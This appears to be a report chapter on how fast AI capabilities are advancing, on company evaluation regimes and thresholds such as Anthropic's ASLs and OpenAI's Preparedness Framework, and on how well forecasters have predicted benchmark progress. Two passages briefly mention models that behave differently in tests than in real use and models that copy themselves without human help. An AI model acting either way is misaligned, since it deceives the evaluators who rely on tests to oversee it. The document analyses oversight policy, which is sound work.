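The newest evidence suggests that the slope may have changed again, at least at one company. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

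The estimate is fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further caveats from METR: the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

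Epoch's public scores allow a partial check. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, or 1.5 times if the period runs to late July, when Claude Opus 5 came out with a slightly lower score than Fable 5. The best score from any company kept rising at about 15 points a year over the same period, so some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with OpenAI, which had been ahead in 2025.

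Forecasters do not seem to have expected a change this large. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Thezvi adds that, from public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the slope otherwise stayed the same. METR's case for a steeper slope depends partly on models that Anthropic finished between July and October but had not released, so nobody outside the company could have included them in a forecast.

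## Warning systems built on these forecasts, and their record to 2026

Developers see their new models first, so early warning of a dangerous ability depends heavily on what they look for and how they act on the results. In 2023, researchers and companies began to write rules for both.

### Testing weaker models first

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed that developers test frontier models for abilities that could help cause a disaster on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper, by 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, lists nine such abilities, including breaking into computer systems, helping to build weapons and developing other AI systems.

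The warning is supposed to come from weaker models. Before a large training run, the developer tests models from earlier runs and small experimental ones, and tries to forecast the results of the planned run. It also looks for behaviour that gets worse with scale, as the Inverse Scaling Prize did. During the run, researchers repeat the tests regularly. If the results are alarming, the developer can delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a smaller model.

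Shevlane and colleagues also advise developers to have other work ready for their chips in case they have to pause, and not to promise customers or investors a model's release date. A company that has made such a promise has a strong reason to explain away a bad test result.

### Anthropic's intervals and safety margin

In September 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added numbers to a plan of this kind. ARC Evals (now METR) helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose significant danger.

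ASL-3 is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse of AI, or if it succeeds half the time on a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to a level before the safeguards for that level were ready.

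Anthropic's policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed to make the tests sensitive enough to give a positive result at about a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the real threshold.

Suppose a model falls just short of a positive result at one test. By the next test, its effective compute has quadrupled, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 from the sixfold margin. If training continues, the company has to finish its tests, interpret them and decide what to do before effective compute grows by another 50%.

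Anthropic also promised to forecast each model's abilities before training, including the chance that it would reach the next ASL. These forecasts were meant only to inform people such as executives and the board. Under the policy, only a test on an existing model could stop a training run.

### OpenAI's use of forecasts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, gave forecasts more authority. It rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that rating was High or lower.

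OpenAI's framework required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Its restrictions applied to models that had reached a given level and, in place of a numerical safety margin, to models that "are forecasted to reach" it. OpenAI explained that it included forecasts because many safeguards, such as stronger security, take time to put in place.

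One of its hypothetical scenarios shows how this was meant to work. OpenAI's staff discover a much better way of prompting models. They update their scaling estimates and find that a model in training will probably reach the Critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The chief executive accepts the forecast, and the company stops developing the model until it has adequate safeguards.

In this example the warning comes early and the company acts on it, but the warning is useful only if the forecast is right. The framework does not specify how much error to allow for, although Epoch AI's back-test had shown that forecasts for single tasks can be far off. Forecasts of cyberattack ability could have the same problem, because carrying out a whole attack is closer to a single difficult task than to an average over hundreds of easy ones.

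### Months between models, weeks within a run

The table converts compute into months to show how much time these rules allow. It uses growth rates of fivefold a year for training compute and 12- to 15-fold a year for effective compute, in line with the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The last two columns show how quickly a single 100-day run passes through the same increases if it uses computing power at a constant rate.

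| Increase | Between models, by training compute | Between models, by effective compute | Final increase within a run | The increase before that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI's test interval) | 5 months | 3 months | 50 days | 25 days |
| 4× (Anthropic's test interval) | 10 months | 6–7 months | 75 days | 19 days |
| 6× (Anthropic's margin) | 13 months | 8–9 months | 83 days | 14 days |
| 10× | 17 months | 10–11 months | 90 days | 9 days |

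Training compute takes about 17 months to grow tenfold between finished models. Both companies can have less time than that between increases, because their rules count effective compute, which grows faster, and because a large run passes through its early increases in days or weeks.

Suppose a company trains a new model for 100 days with ten times the compute of its last one, using the same methods. The new model passes the old one's compute on day 10 and reaches four times that amount, when testing is due, on day 40. If the real threshold is at only 1.5 times the compute used by then, the model reaches it on day 60, which leaves the company 20 days to complete the tests. Anthropic admits that such tests may take a long time because they probably involve fine-tuning the model.

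Twenty days is long enough to pause a training run, but probably too short to protect a model against professional thieves or find out whether a suspected danger is real. Finding out took researchers almost a year in the case of GPT-4 and biological attacks. A warning during a training run is therefore useful mainly to a company willing to stop and wait.

Tests midway through training can also give results that are too low. Anthropic notes that a partly trained model has not yet had all its fine-tuning and may not show everything the finished model will be able to do. It planned to do some fine-tuning for these tests and relied on the safety margin to cover the rest.

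### Gains larger than the margin

The margin also has to cover improvements to a finished model, which can be equivalent to more than a sixfold increase in training compute. Toolformer's gain on some tests was equivalent to at least 20 times the training compute. A gain that large on a dangerous task would take a model from just below Anthropic's warning level to more than three times the effective compute of the real threshold, without another large training run.

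Anthropic had partly foreseen this. It counted a model as ASL-3 if further work, using the best techniques known at the time, could make the model dangerous for less than 1 percent of what it cost to train. Testing every three months would catch newer techniques, but only after somebody had invented them. The policy suggested tracking effective compute through measures such as a model's loss on a test set, but loss on ordinary text would not show what a model gains from using a search engine or a calculator.

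Reasoning models made this problem much more important. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped the rule about doublings of effective compute. It requires tests for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and for agents used only inside the company if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI says that advances in reasoning can produce new abilities with less training, so it releases better models more often and needs faster, automated tests.

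The change makes sense because training compute had become a poorer guide to ability. But a test shortly before release detects an ability the model already has, which leaves little time to prepare. The 2025 framework allows earlier tests if forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous during development. Under the framework, OpenAI will also start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but neither provision sets a fixed interval.

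OpenAI's framework includes a measure of self-improving AI that would give a warning only after months of rapid progress. Under this measure, a model counts as Critical if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Three months at that pace would equal 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI agent better than human research scientists.

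Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use, so a low score does not prove that an ability is absent.

### How forecasters did on MATH and MMLU

A warning system also needs people who can judge where a trend is heading. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the platform Hypermind to forecast the best scores on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH (a set of problems from mathematics competitions). The forecasters did badly in the first year. They predicted a top score of 12.7 percent on MATH for mid-2022, but a model called Minerva raised the record from 7 to 50 percent that summer.

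Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, checked the next set of forecasts, including his own from July 2022 for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41 percent chance to that score or a lower one. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile, so both were close to the middle of his range. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better.

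Hypermind's forecast for MATH was good this time, but the MMLU result was far above its predicted range. Its median MMLU forecast was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had pointed out in 2022 that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a larger tournament in 2023. AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on other subjects, had predicted MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent. Minerva reached 50 percent around the time they answered, and they raised their forecasts in the second round.

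Steinhardt wrote his review before the 2024 results were known, so he compared the second-round forecasts with Metaculus forecasts from August 2023. For each group, the table gives the Metaculus probability that the 2024 score would exceed a level that the group had given only a 5 percent chance of being exceeded.

| Benchmark | Above the superforecasters' level | Above the AI experts' level |
|---|---|---|
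| MATH | 25% | 15% |
| MMLU | 50% | 30% |

This compares one forecast with another, and Metaculus had an extra year of information. Still, it suggests that both groups were too confident that progress would be slow, especially the superforecasters, whose general skill at forecasting did not make up for knowing less about AI.

Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH and thought together they might add 14 percentage points. The gain was 18 points by his count. Most of the sources contributed, but he had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data.

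Steinhardt's question also excluded calculators. In August 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3 percent on MATH when it could run code. His forecast was accurate for the test he had specified, but it was about 15 points below what GPT-4 could soon score with a widely useful tool. A forecast of a dangerous ability could likewise be accurate for the specified test but underestimate what a model can do with tools.

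### Experts who keep predicting the same delay

Most AI researchers do not make forecasts regularly, and their record is worse. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded two surveys by Katja Grace. For the 2016 survey, she asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a good high-school history essay. By the time Alexander graded the answers, the median prediction was too early for six milestones and too late for six others. Only one result fell outside the experts' 90 percent range.

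Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different experts. This time, AI reached nine milestones earlier than the median prediction and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the 90 percent range. Five of them came with ChatGPT, three months after the survey, when the experts had expected them to take four to ten years. The experts also predicted future dates for some things AI had already done, such as beating a champion at poker.

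Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years based on how hard a task sounds, whatever year it is. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted dates moved back by a median of three years. If he is right, the 2016 survey did well partly by luck, because "about six years" was a good answer then.

A warning system that relied on such surveys would have failed in 2022. The experts could see that scaling laws were holding and language models were improving quickly, but their answers barely reflected either trend.

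### Good forecasts for 2025, except in cybersecurity

Forecasters who follow AI closely have since done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. Most respondents were fairly junior. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was more inclined than most to expect fast progress.

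| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

(On RE-Bench, 1 is the level of a human expert. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 24 percent on FrontierMath around the time of the survey.)

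Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right, and the software forecast was 7 points too high. The least accurate forecast was 20 points too low, and it was for the benchmark most directly related to a dangerous ability.

These results also give a rough check on the forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues made for January 2026 by extrapolating from release dates. They predicted 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified with the best public set-up, which was 6 points above the actual result at the end of 2025, and 66 percent on Cybench, which was 16 points below the actual result. Two quite different methods therefore did reasonably well on software and badly underestimated progress in cybersecurity. Pimpale's group had noted that few people had yet tried hard to do well on Cybench, which may explain part of the group's error.

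Survey respondents had evidence of the trend but did not always use it. Epoch AI's reviewer read the reasons a few dozen of them gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extrapolating from earlier scores. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. Forecasting published scores requires predicting what companies will disclose as well as what their models can do.

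The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, shortened its estimate of how long AI's cyber abilities take to double, and newer models then exceeded even that faster trend.

The survey also covered OpenAI's risk ratings. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from Low to Medium in 2025, and a 65 percent chance that the autonomy rating would do the same. Epoch AI judges that both happened. Forecasters gave only a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from Medium to High, and that happened too. Events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often, so this single miss is weak evidence about their judgement. But many forecasters wrote that they doubted models would give meaningful help to non-experts, and Epoch AI concludes that they were wrong.

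### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cybersecurity rating then rose from High in February 2026 to Critical in September. Under the 2025 framework, a model is rated High if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

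The lower rating came first, so the scale gave some notice. But at the growth rates used above, effective compute grows four- to fivefold in seven months, less than the sixfold margin Anthropic set in 2023 between a warning and the threshold it was meant to protect. The comparison is rough, because ratings change only when a company has a new model to rate, and much of the gain may have come from post-training.

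OpenAI also had little in place for the Critical level when it wrote the 2025 framework. The framework lists security controls and protections against misuse for a High model, but for a Critical one it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified the safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. If it had waited until a model was first rated High to start work on those safeguards, it would have had seven months to specify and build them.

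### Whether gradual progress gave enough notice

There is a good case that nobody should have been surprised. OpenAI described Critical cyber abilities in December 2023, nearly three years before it gave a model that rating, and kept much of the description in 2025. In April 2025 it wrote that its systems would "soon have the capability to create meaningful risk of severe harm". Anthropic had warned in 2023 that the next generation of models might reach ASL-3. Publicly available scores on programming and cybersecurity tests also rose over those years.

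This notice described the kind of danger to expect but gave only vague timing, such as "soon" and "the next generation", so a hospital or a power company could not tell how quickly it had to repair its computer systems. The public also paid less attention than forecasters had expected. In the survey for 2025, the median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

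The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio 2024), an interim report by 75 experts, found "no consensus on how to predict future progress". Looking at the same scaling curves, some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely.

### The false comfort of a single score

Many people follow AI through one number, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's time horizon. No particular value of a general score corresponds to the point at which AI becomes able to hack or design weapons. Critics argue that relying on one number encourages a false sense of security, because it leads people to expect that AI will pass through recognisable levels and that everybody will at some point see that it has become dangerous and agree to act.

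People also find it hard to predict the order in which AI will gain abilities. In Grace's 2022 survey, the order in which experts expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order. They expected AI to master the video game *Angry Birds* first. When Alexander wrote, AI could produce history essays but still had not beaten the best human players of that game.

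Ruan and colleagues found that models' abilities rise together on standard benchmarks, so a model with a higher index score is probably better at many things, including some that nobody tested.

However, a strong correlation is also a reason for concern. The hope that a limited accident will alert people assumes that AI becomes able to do moderate harm well before it can do extreme harm. The more closely dangerous abilities rise together, the less time there is between the two. Testing each dangerous ability separately, as Shevlane and colleagues proposed, avoids some of the false reassurance an index can give, but only for the abilities tested.

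### What companies promise to do with a warning

A timely and accurate warning helps only if somebody acts on it. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which the company's policy page, as copied on Longterm Wiki, calls "a comprehensive rewrite".

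According to Semafor, the rewrite dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause, so the company would no longer stop development for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. The policy centres on a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports. It also has a section on external review of the reports and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

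The new approach gives outsiders more to read, and external reviewers may notice a danger the company has missed. It is weaker in the situation Anthropic wrote the original policy for, when a test shows that a model is close to a threshold and the safeguards are not ready.

In 2025, OpenAI made its own rules partly dependent on its rivals. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

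Both companies have a reason for such clauses. If a careful developer stops while a less careful one continues, the dangerous model may still be built, and the careful developer will have less influence over how people use it. But the clauses also mean that a developer may continue even when a test detects a dangerous ability in time, and close competition makes this more likely.
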